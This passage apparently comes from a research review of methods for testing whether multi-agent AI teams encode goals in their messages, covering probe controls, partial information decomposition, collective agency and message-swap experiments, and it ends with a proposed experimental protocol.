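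I(G; M | O) = Σ p(o) Σ p(g, m|o) log₂ [ p(g, m|o) / (p(g|o) p(m|o)) ].

This measures the information about the goal within each group of episodes that share an observation, then averages over the groups. The table compares P with a robot that reads the screen and names the corner.

| | Message names the colour | Message names the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, original episodes | 85% | 100% |
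| I(G; M) | 1.15 bits | 2 bits |
| I(G; M \| O) | 0 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Probe accuracy, red crates with corners assigned equally often | 25% | 100% |

The second robot's messages contain the whole goal, but their conditional information is only 0.85 bits because the colour already supplies the other 1.15. If all crates of a given colour went to the same corner, the conditional information would be zero for both robots. No analysis of those episodes could then tell the robots apart, so it is better to assign goals independently of everything else the sender sees.

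We must also leave the screen out of the observation we hold fixed, because the screen reveals the goal and no message could then add anything. To find out what the receiver could learn from a message, we should instead condition on what the receiver sees.

A probe that ignores the observation can also miss a goal. Suppose the corners and colours are each numbered from 0 to 3 and are independent, and P sends the sum of the two numbers, subtracting 4 if the sum is 4 or more. Each message is then equally likely for every corner, so a probe given only the messages is right 25% of the time, while one also given the colour is always right.

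With camera images or long histories, there are too many distinct observations to group episodes by observation. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes an alternative that trains two probes. One receives the baseline information, here the observation, with zeros in place of the message. The other receives the observation and the real message. The difference in their losses estimates how much information the message adds in a form this kind of probe can use.

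The estimated mutual information between messages and goals can also be too high when there are few episodes for each observation. With four goals, seven symbols and 100 episodes for each observation, the simplest estimate averages about 0.13 bits even if messages and goals are independent. Shuffling the goals among episodes with the same observation shows how large this error is.

### Time steps, memorised cases and untrained networks

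Suppose an agent sends A for the first ten steps of every episode and B after that. Episodes with distant goals last longer, so B occurs mostly in those, and a probe that pools all the steps will beat chance at predicting the goal. Comparing messages from the same step removes this advantage. The chance baseline also needs recalculating at each step, because by step 15 most of the episodes still running have distant goals.

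Memorisation is harder to detect from accuracy alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these control labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control labels.

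| Probe | Parts of speech | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. For messages about goals, we could give each warehouse layout a random corner as its control label. A probe that predicts these labels must be using the messages to recognise layouts, and it could predict real goals the same way if each layout usually has the same goal. Testing the probe on new layouts prevents this. The risk is greatest with long or real-valued messages, since a single symbol from a set of seven can't identify many layouts.

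*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language, and that simple probes are more likely to miss what a representation contains. The right probe probably depends on the question. We should use the best probe available, and test it on new layouts, to find out whether the goal is in the messages at all. A probe about as powerful as the receiver would be more informative about whether the receiver could extract the goal.

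*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper reproduces this kind of error with a language model whose weights are random. A simple probe used the model's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, and it did better than chance even though the model had learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features in a network.

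If a sender's only input is one of four goals and its message is a list of real numbers, random weights will almost certainly produce a different list for each goal. A probe could then decode the goal with 100% accuracy before the sender has had any training. A fair test therefore compares a trained sender with an untrained one of the same design. This comparison still can't detect goal information that enters messages through shared layers as an agent learns to act. Detecting that requires a further comparison with agents trained with scrambled messages.

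### A model of method: messages about an agent's own state

Wu and Xiao (2026) combine several of these controls in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They study whether agents learn to refer to themselves, and don't claim that the agents are conscious. Each of two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first step of a ten-step episode. At every step, each agent sends one of seven tokens, one of which means silence, and chooses two acts, one that has to fit its own state and one that has to fit its partner's.

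The study concerns an agent's state, not its goal. An agent's right act depends on its partner's state, the step, and a number, called the context, that only the acting agent sees. The sender therefore cannot tell its partner what to do. Zollman's test classifies signals by whether they carry information about the state or about the act, and by that test these messages are closer to reports than to instructions.

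Wu and Xiao measured the mutual information between a message and each agent's state. In contexts absent from training, messages carried 0.144 bits about the sender's own state and 0.004 bits about the partner's. A complete report of the state would carry 1.58 bits. The ratio between the two measurements is about 36, below the pass mark of 100 they had set, but it means little because the partner's figure is so close to zero. The average is probably low partly because agents are penalized for speaking and so are often silent.

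They planned further tests to find out what the messages depend on:

- Calculate the conditional mutual information between message and context, given the sender's state, to see whether the code changes with context.
- Change the sender's state while keeping everything else the same, and see whether its usual message changes. Then do the same with the partner's state.
- Replace all incoming messages with silence. In training contexts, this lowered the accuracy of acts about the partner's state from 91.1% to 33.3%, which is chance.

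Probes on the agents' hidden states identified the partner's state 33.4% of the time at the first step, which served as a control because no message had arrived yet, and 99.9% of the time two steps later. In the unfamiliar contexts, probes could still identify the partner's state perfectly, but the agents' acts about it were right only 32.9% of the time, no better than chance. The receiver had the information but couldn't use it to choose the right act.

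The yoked control comes from a second part of the study, in which each agent also received a copy of its own last token. A quarter of the time, a random token replaced the copy. Agents learned to respond to mismatches by speaking again, and forcing a mismatch raised the probability of speaking at the next step by 0.2306. In the yoked version, each agent instead received its own token from the same step of a different episode. This preserved how often each token occurred at each step but broke the connection with the current episode. The effect of a mismatch fell to about 0.000002, although these agents communicated nearly as well as the others. Wu and Xiao had decided how to interpret the yoked results before seeing them.

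The same substitution would make a good control for goal probes. We would pair each goal with the sender's message from the same step of another episode and train a second probe on these pairs. Any success this probe had would come from the step and from how often each message occurs, because the message would have no other connection to the goal.

Wu and Xiao also argue for studying messages as well as hidden states. A researcher who probes a hidden state has to decide what to look for, whereas training on the task determines what a message contains. This reason is only partly convincing, because Wu and Xiao still had to choose which variables to compare the messages with. Researchers can also observe messages from outside, replace them, and check whether the partner's success depends on them. This reason is stronger, because replacing a message removes all of its content at once, while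 removing information from a hidden state can leave some behind. When Wu and Xiao removed the hidden-state directions that one probe had used to read a token, a new probe still recovered the token 43% of the time, against 14% by chance.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates part of the search for what messages mean. The algorithm groups messages by an attribute of the picture, such as shape, and looks for positions in the message where the symbol stays the same within a group but differs between groups. In one code, it found patterns for shapes but none for their relative positions. The analyst still has to supply the attributes, and the method works poorly when each message stands for a whole concept.

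### Probes and behaviour in a single agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine probes with tests of behaviour. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. The model also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key first, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key was useless.

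The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe identified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, against 39.1% for a linear probe on the same grids. The nonlinear probe placed the goal within two squares of its true location on average. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell. A linear probe can only add the contributions of these inputs, so it couldn't compute whether the cell matched a position encoded in the activations, even if that encoding was linear.

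This study's main addition is a way to tell whether an agent that moves away from its goal isn't pursuing it or has a mistaken map. Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the best moves on the decoded map and found that 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The 57.9% figure needs a baseline, because two of the four moves on an open grid often bring the agent closer to its goal, so many mistakes would count as optimal even on a badly decoded map.

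They also decoded the model's coming moves. A probe predicted the next move 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned about the task, compared with 41.5% before. Longer sequences were easier to decode before reasoning than after, though the probe got only 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely right, compared with 0.1% by chance. To check whether the probe was solving the maze itself, they varied the probe's size. The largest probe did not consistently do better, which suggests that much of the information came from the model.

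The evidence that the model uses these representations is weaker. Replacing activations changed its choices only when done in all layers at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The goal's location was also in the text the model read, so decoding it shows at least that the activations preserve that input. The study shows how to test for a goal representation inside one agent, without messages.

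### The objection that the experimenter chooses the goals

A probe always outputs one of the labels it was trained on. If the labels are four corners, it will output a corner even if the agent is heading for the nearest charging point. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and we can always draw finer distinctions between its possible goals. In their view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the experimenter's model of it, not a goal the system has independently of that model.

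They add that the same goal can take different forms inside different systems, and that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking only for something yellow. To show the limits of probes, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify each network's task from its weights. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance.

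This experiment is weak evidence about messages. A network's weights determine what it does, so they almost certainly contained information about the task that the probes failed to extract, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their choice of probe may explain the failure. A probe on messages can also be trained on the same sender with different goals, so it doesn't need to work on other teams, whose codes may differ. In Wu and Xiao's study, no two runs produced the same code, and a token from another run's sender was on average almost useless to a receiver.

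The best reply to the main objection is that the results still depend on the agents, even though we choose which candidate goals to test. In an experiment with private goals, the designer assigns each goal, so the candidates are values of a known variable rather than guesses about what the agent wants. The experiment can then test whether P's message changes when only its screen changes, and the robot that named colours shows that the answer can be no. It can also test whether a different message sends the receiver to a different corner.

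Distinguishing finer candidates requires further tests, such as moving the blue landmark after the request in Mordatch and Abbeel's experiment, or offering the mouse a yellow block instead of cheese. If no available test can distinguish two candidates, we should claim only what they have in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a problem of identifiability, in which several explanations fit the same data equally well. It recommends more targeted interventions when several causes could produce the same behaviour.

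The reply supports only narrow claims, such as "these messages distinguish these four corners in this warehouse". Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this, since they grant that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

Their objection is stronger when the goal belongs to the group. Nobody assigns such a goal to the team on a screen, so the experimenter has to propose one, and the shared reward is only one candidate. Inferring goals from behaviour is also harder when agents respond to one another. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse sees another mouse walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A shared reward removes the motive to bluff, but one robot may still move away from the crate's destination to make room for its partner.

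## Tests for a goal held by the group as a whole

Suppose a crate belongs at either the north or the south end of a corridor with equal probability, so the goal is one bit. In one team, robots P and Q both see the goal, and each sends it as a message. In another team, each robot sees the result of a separate coin flip and sends that result. The crate belongs in the north if the coins match and in the south if they differ, so the goal is the exclusive-or of two random bits.

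| What an observer reads | Each message copies the goal | The goal is the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| P's message alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Q's message alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both messages | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second team, north and south are equally likely even if we know how P's coin landed, because Q's coin could have landed either way. Even a powerful probe can't predict the direction better than chance from one robot's messages, but it can be right every time if it reads both robots' messages.

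The first team's information is redundant (several sources each carry it), while the second team's is synergistic (it is available only from the sources taken together). *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares redundancy to posting the same plain letter twice, and synergy to posting a coded letter and its decoding instructions separately. Synergy looks like a promising sign of a goal that belongs to the group, since no single member's messages contain the goal. But researchers disagree about how to measure synergy, and a group can carry synergistic information that it never uses.

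### Why the definitions are disputed

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two messages M_P and M_Q tell us about a goal G into four parts: redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique information U_P and U_Q that only one message carries. The parts must satisfy

I(M_P; G) = R + U_P

I(M_Q; G) = R + U_Q

I(M_P, M_Q; G) = R + U_P + U_Q + S.

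We can measure the left-hand sides, but that leaves three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only the difference S − R, which is −1 for the copied goal and +1 for the exclusive-or. If no part can be negative, each of those two cases has a single solution, but most cases have more than one.

In one example, two robots, P and Q, each know half of the goal. P's message gives the column of the crate's corner and Q's gives the row, so each message carries 1 bit and together they carry 2. Synergy minus redundancy (S − R) is therefore 0, which doesn't determine either value. S and R could both be 0, with each robot holding 1 bit of unique information, or both could be 1. Williams and Beer's original measure gives the second answer. Critics soon objected that two independent bits should not count as shared information. Liardi and colleagues count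 at least 19 approaches to dividing information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, with no consensus on the best.

The trouble goes deeper than a poor first choice of measure. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can keep three familiar properties of information:

- No part is negative.
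- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- Information about a two-part goal equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known.

The crate's corner shows how they conflict, because the same messages about the same corner give different amounts of shared information depending on how we describe the corner. If we describe it by its column and then its row, only P's message gives information about the column and only Q's gives information about the row, so the robots share 0 bits. If we instead describe it by its diagonal (north-west to south-east, or the other one) and then its column, neither message alone gives any information about the diagonal. But once we know the diagonal, either message is enough to identify the corner, so the robots share 1 bit.

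With three messages, even the total can be wrong. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, describes a known case in which the sources are two random bits and their exclusive-or, and the target is all three bits. The sources carry 2 bits in total, but any measure that meets a standard set of conditions finds three parts of 1 bit each, for a total of 3. Each bit is available both from its own source and from the other two together, and such a measure counts the three bits as separate pieces of information.

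None of this affects the left-hand sides of the equations, so a study of a team's goal can report the information each message carries and the information the messages carry jointly, without relying on a particular value of S.

### Synergy that nobody uses

The urns in the Lewis game are an example of idle synergy. Identifying the rule that the pair trained under requires both players' urns, and neither player can see both sets. The two coin messages would be just as idle if they went only to a logbook. An outside decoder could read the goal from the log every time, but the crate would not move.

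Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode a stimulus from brain activity that the animal may not use. *MINT*, a toolbox for analysing neural recordings, includes a measure called intersection information, the part of the recorded information that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. For a team, we could replace the stimulus with the goal and the choice with the team's joint action. The measure would rule out the logbook, but it would still be correlational, and it relies on the same disputed decomposition.

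If the team does use the coins, how it uses them matters. Suppose Q receives P's message and compares it with its own coin. Q then has the whole goal and can direct P, so the synergy between the messages shows only that the information was divided between the robots before the exchange. The robots could also act without either of them learning the goal. Suppose the crate starts out facing north and must end up facing north if the coins match and south if they differ. If each robot turns the crate 180 degrees when its own coin shows heads, the crate will always end up facing the right way. But if someone then turns it, neither robot can tell that it is facing the wrong way, so the group can't correct the result even though it acted on synergistic information.

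### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and they did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

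Agents that all use the same strategy usually fail at this task. If the target is 237 and all ten agents guess 23, the total is 230, so they all move up to 24 and the total becomes 240. The group can go back and forth indefinitely. For the group to succeed, some agents have to guess differently from the rest, for example with seven guessing 24 and three guessing 23.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

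Three tests looked for structure at the level of the group, using each guess's deviation from an equal share of the target:

- *Emergence capacity* is the synergy in two agents' current guesses about the pair's next guesses.
- The *practical criterion* takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it. A positive score means that the whole predicts more than the sum of its parts.
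- The *coalition test* measures how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, and how much they add to the best pair among them.

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, to allow for patterns that arise by chance.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
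| Practical criterion, typical score | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Three agents' information about the next error | About zero | About zero | Above zero |
| Gain over the best pair | Slightly above zero | About zero | About zero |

Riedl concludes that such groups have a capacity for emergence, and that the third prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated group. The second claim has better support than the first, because groups were assigned to prompts at random and the agents' guesses reliably predicted the group's error only in the third condition. Even there, the guesses of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the best pair, so the coordination was mostly redundant.

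The evidence for synergy is more fragile. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than we would expect by chance, so the result depends on pooling all the groups. Emergence capacity can show synergy even between two agents that never interact. If each agent tends to repeat its last guess, their current guesses predict their next guesses in the same way that the column and the row give the corner, and this counts as synergy under Williams and Beer's measure, which Riedl used. One of the comparisons shuffles the rounds in short blocks, but this also breaks up each agent's own habits, so independent agents could still score above the shuffled data.

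Riedl also used a second measure, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two messages' mutual informations. Riedl describes this measure as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The equations above imply the opposite, because raising R while the mutual informations stay fixed raises S by the same amount.

A stricter comparison used simulated agents that follow the feedback without coordinating. When guesses were sorted into three levels instead of two, only the third condition beat this baseline. When the same three levels were used with a simpler correction for trends over time, the third condition was the only one that did not beat it. Riedl attributes the second result to sparse data, but the finding needs replication because it reverses with the choice of correction.

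Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl then tested whether redundancy and synergy in the first ten rounds predicted which groups would succeed. Neither predicted success alone, but their interaction was positive (0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy increases the factor by which a unit of synergy multiplies the odds of success by 27% (e^0.24 ≈ 1.27). Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both alignment on the target and complementary roles. This interpretation fits the arithmetic of the task well, but the experiment randomised the prompts, not redundancy or synergy, so something else may have produced the pattern. The estimated effect of the third prompt on success through increased synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

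For the question of a shared goal, the larger limitation is that the tests measure only how the agents' behaviour fits together. Every agent's prompt states the goal of reaching the mystery number, though no agent knows the number. The synergy concerns the group's next guesses or errors, which leaves open whether anything represents the goal. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from it, noting that similar structure appears in simple reinforcement learners.

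Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) turn this approach into a general standard in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. They accept that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, or which outcome, time span and measure to use. They also separate detecting synergy from locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it, and warn that synergy in observed data does not by itself support a causal claim.

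Their checklist includes testing methods on cases with known answers, including the copy, the exclusive-or, and two sources with unique information. This would catch the problem with the independent agents. Riedl and Rosas also call a negative score on the practical criterion inconclusive, because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent. Suppose ten agents all store the same one-bit goal and always act on it together. The group's state predicts its next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's state gives the same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A low score is therefore no evidence against a shared goal, and may occur because every agent has the goal.

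### Agency without a representation

Another test is whether we can predict the group's behaviour by treating it as one agent, without examining what each member represents. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make this precise with causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. We change something in the detailed model, such as a member's preferences, and work out what the group does. Then we translate the change into the simple model and work out what its single agent does. If the results match for every translatable change, the simple model is a valid abstraction. The group counts as a collective agent if the single agent also responds rationally in pursuit of some goal. They exclude trivial cases, such as a score that never varies, because any system maximises it.

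Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and it aims to predict accurately. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest, so neither part aims at the reward itself.

Suppose action 0 leads to a green state 20% of the time and action 1 does so 90% of the time. Otherwise, each leads to a red state. If only the green state brings a reward of 1, the critic rates the actions 0.2 and 0.9, and the actor picks action 1. If we move the reward to the red state, the critic learns new ratings of 0.8 and 0.1, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities if the critic's predictions are correct. The single-agent model has no critic, so we cannot use it to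 predict what would happen if the critic broke down.

The second example has five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen has preferences about pollution, and each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a goal of its own. The baseline always predicted that the levels would stay the same.

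| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first rule, the country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility, so the one-agent model is exactly right. The result for median voting is harder to interpret. A neural network took the changes to all the citizens' preferences as input and produced one number for each country's goal, and the model then calculated the five pollution levels from those numbers. But the model can produce any five pollution levels if given the right five numbers. The low error therefore shows that the network could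 learn how the votes respond, but it might have done so equally well without using goals. Comparing it with a network that predicted pollution directly would have shown whether using goals improved the predictions.

The third rule fails for a similar reason, since no model can predict the outcome without knowing who will decide. If the same citizen always decided, the country would behave exactly like one agent with that citizen's goal. The behavioural account therefore cannot distinguish a group with its own goal from one that a single member directs.

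A shared reward does not guarantee collective agency on this account. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. When both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there, whereas a single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Agents in Lewis games can get stuck in partly pooled codes in the same way. The two agents do form a collective agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, so whether they count as one depends on how they reason as well as on their rewards.

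Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that if the members' policies would stay the same whatever else changed, the group is at most a trivial agent in any simple model that keeps everything the members observe. This bears on trained teams because a neural network's policy is fixed in this sense once training ends. The network can respond to a new goal on its screen, but its policy will not change if the reward changes. To apply this account to a team, we would have to change the reward, let the team retrain, and see whether the one-agent model predicts what the team learns to do.

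The definition does not mention representation, so a country could meet it even if no citizen, ballot or law stated the country's goal, and a team could meet it without exchanging any messages. Meeting it would support a claim about how the group responds to change, but we would need other tests to learn whether the group's messages represent its goal.

### Swapping messages between episodes

One such test is to swap in a message from another episode, as in the studies of listening, and observe what the whole group does. If the message carries a goal, the swap should change the outcome in a particular way and not just worsen performance.

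The clearest demonstrations come from language models with specially trained channels. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that produce an answer by repeatedly revising a whole draft. One model compressed its internal state into four vectors and passed them to another, which had different information about the same problem. The table gives the receiving model's accuracy.

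| Task | No message | Right message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of facts split between the agents | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Asking for a code and receiving it | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions with split evidence | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the first task, the receiver followed the content of the message. When the researchers changed the sender's fact, the receiver chose the answer that fitted the new fact 72.9% of the time.

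The second task comes closest to communicating a private goal. One agent knows which of ten codes it needs, and the other has the list but doesn't know which code to send, so the first has to ask before the second can answer. With only one exchange, just before the final decision, accuracy was 10.8%. For the science questions, where each agent could interpret its own evidence first, one late exchange did better than four earlier ones (87.8% against 80.8%). A swap at the wrong moment could therefore miss a message's effect. These results don't show whether agents would invent such messages, because the researchers trained the channel directly to carry this content.

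The replacement message should resemble the original in everything except its content. *LatBridge* (2026) takes replacements from problems of the same type and similar length, and replaces between 0% and 100% of each message. Varying the proportion replaced can reveal whether a receiver needs the whole message or only part of it. The receiver must also have no other way to learn the goal. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found that the right content had large effects where the receiver needed the sender's private information, and small or undetectable effects elsewhere.

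A swapped message may affect what the receiver says before it affects what the receiver does. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), a study of agents that choose tools for cutting fruit, allows for this by measuring the effect of a message on the partner's next choice and next message together. With more than two agents, we should also swap all the agents' messages at once, because the other agents may correct a single swapped one.

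### A proposed protocol

No one of these tests settles where a goal is, but they could do more in combination. The following protocol is a proposal.

1. *Vary the goal.* Assign it at random in each episode, independently of everything else the agents see, and hide the screens once the agents have had time to read them.
2. *Decode it.* Train one probe on each agent's messages and another on all the messages together, with the controls for correlated observations, time steps, memorisation and untrained networks.
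3. *Swap messages.* Use messages from an episode with the same starting position and a different goal, first for one agent and then for all of them, and follow the team to the end of the task.
4. *Disturb the group.* Move the crate partway through, in some episodes with the channel open and in others with it closed. Include some silent periods in training so that silence is familiar.
5. *Replace the members.* Swap one agent for an identically trained one that has not seen the goal, let the team continue, and then replace the others in turn.

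The table applies this to the four arrangements of the crate robots, with four equally likely corners. In the arrangement with copies, P sends the corner once and Q stores it.

| Test | One member directs | Every member has a copy | Each member has a part | No member has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the goal | The crate follows P's screen | The crate follows P's screen | P's screen sets the column, Q's the row | There is no goal to vary without retraining |
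| Decode from P, from Q, from both | 2, 0 and 2 bits | 2, 0 and 2 bits, all in P's first message | 1, 1 and 2 bits | 0, 0 and 0 bits |
| Swap P's messages | The crate goes to the other episode's corner | An early swap sets the robots at odds; a later one does nothing | Only the column changes | There is nothing to swap |
| Move the crate, channel open | They return it | They return it | They return it | They return it |
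| Move the crate, channel closed | It stays where it is | They return it | It stays where it is | They return it |
| Replace P, then Q | They lose the goal with P | The goal survives only if Q passes it on in time | They lose the column, then the row | They carry on as before |

Decoding alone cannot distinguish the first two arrangements, but swapping late messages or closing the channel can. The exclusive-or would make a harder version of the third arrangement, since neither robot's screen or messages would carry any information about the goal.

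A goal that belonged to the group in a stronger sense should produce results that none of the columns predicts without extra assumptions. One such result would be a robot with half the goal giving way to its partner's detour round the pallet, as described earlier. Another would be the goal surviving the replacement of every original member because each newcomer learned it from the team and passed it on. The team would then keep its destination for longer than any member kept a copy of it, although a critic could still correctly say that at each moment the goal was held as individual copies, passed along a chain.

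We can test this numerically with a method adapted from Jørgensen and colleagues. Before disturbing the team, we would fit one model that gives it a single goal and another that gives each member its own goal or habit. We would then compare how well each predicts the results of the swaps, disturbances and replacements. A third model, flexible but without any goals, would guard against the weakness in the voting experiment. If the single-goal model predicted no better than the model of individual members, the objection that a group goal is redundant would stand for that team.

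Researchers have carried out parts of this protocol on different systems. They routinely vary private goals, as in the work of Mordatch and Abbeel and of Kottur and colleagues, and several studies have decoded goals or hidden values from messages. None of the studies of emergent communication discussed so far compares how much can be learned about a team's goal from each message alone and from the messages together. Researchers have replaced messages in the supervised channels described above and in games where the target is private and the receiver acts once. They have not yet tracked the effects of swapped goals through a long task in a team that invented its own code.

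Researchers have studied the last two steps least. Mordatch and Abbeel tested conflicting requests and random starting positions, but they did not push an agent off course after its partner had gone silent. Kondylidis and colleagues introduced new partners, and Rita and colleagues introduced new receivers, to test whether a code worked for newcomers. Neither study replaced a member mid-task to see whether the team still had its goal.
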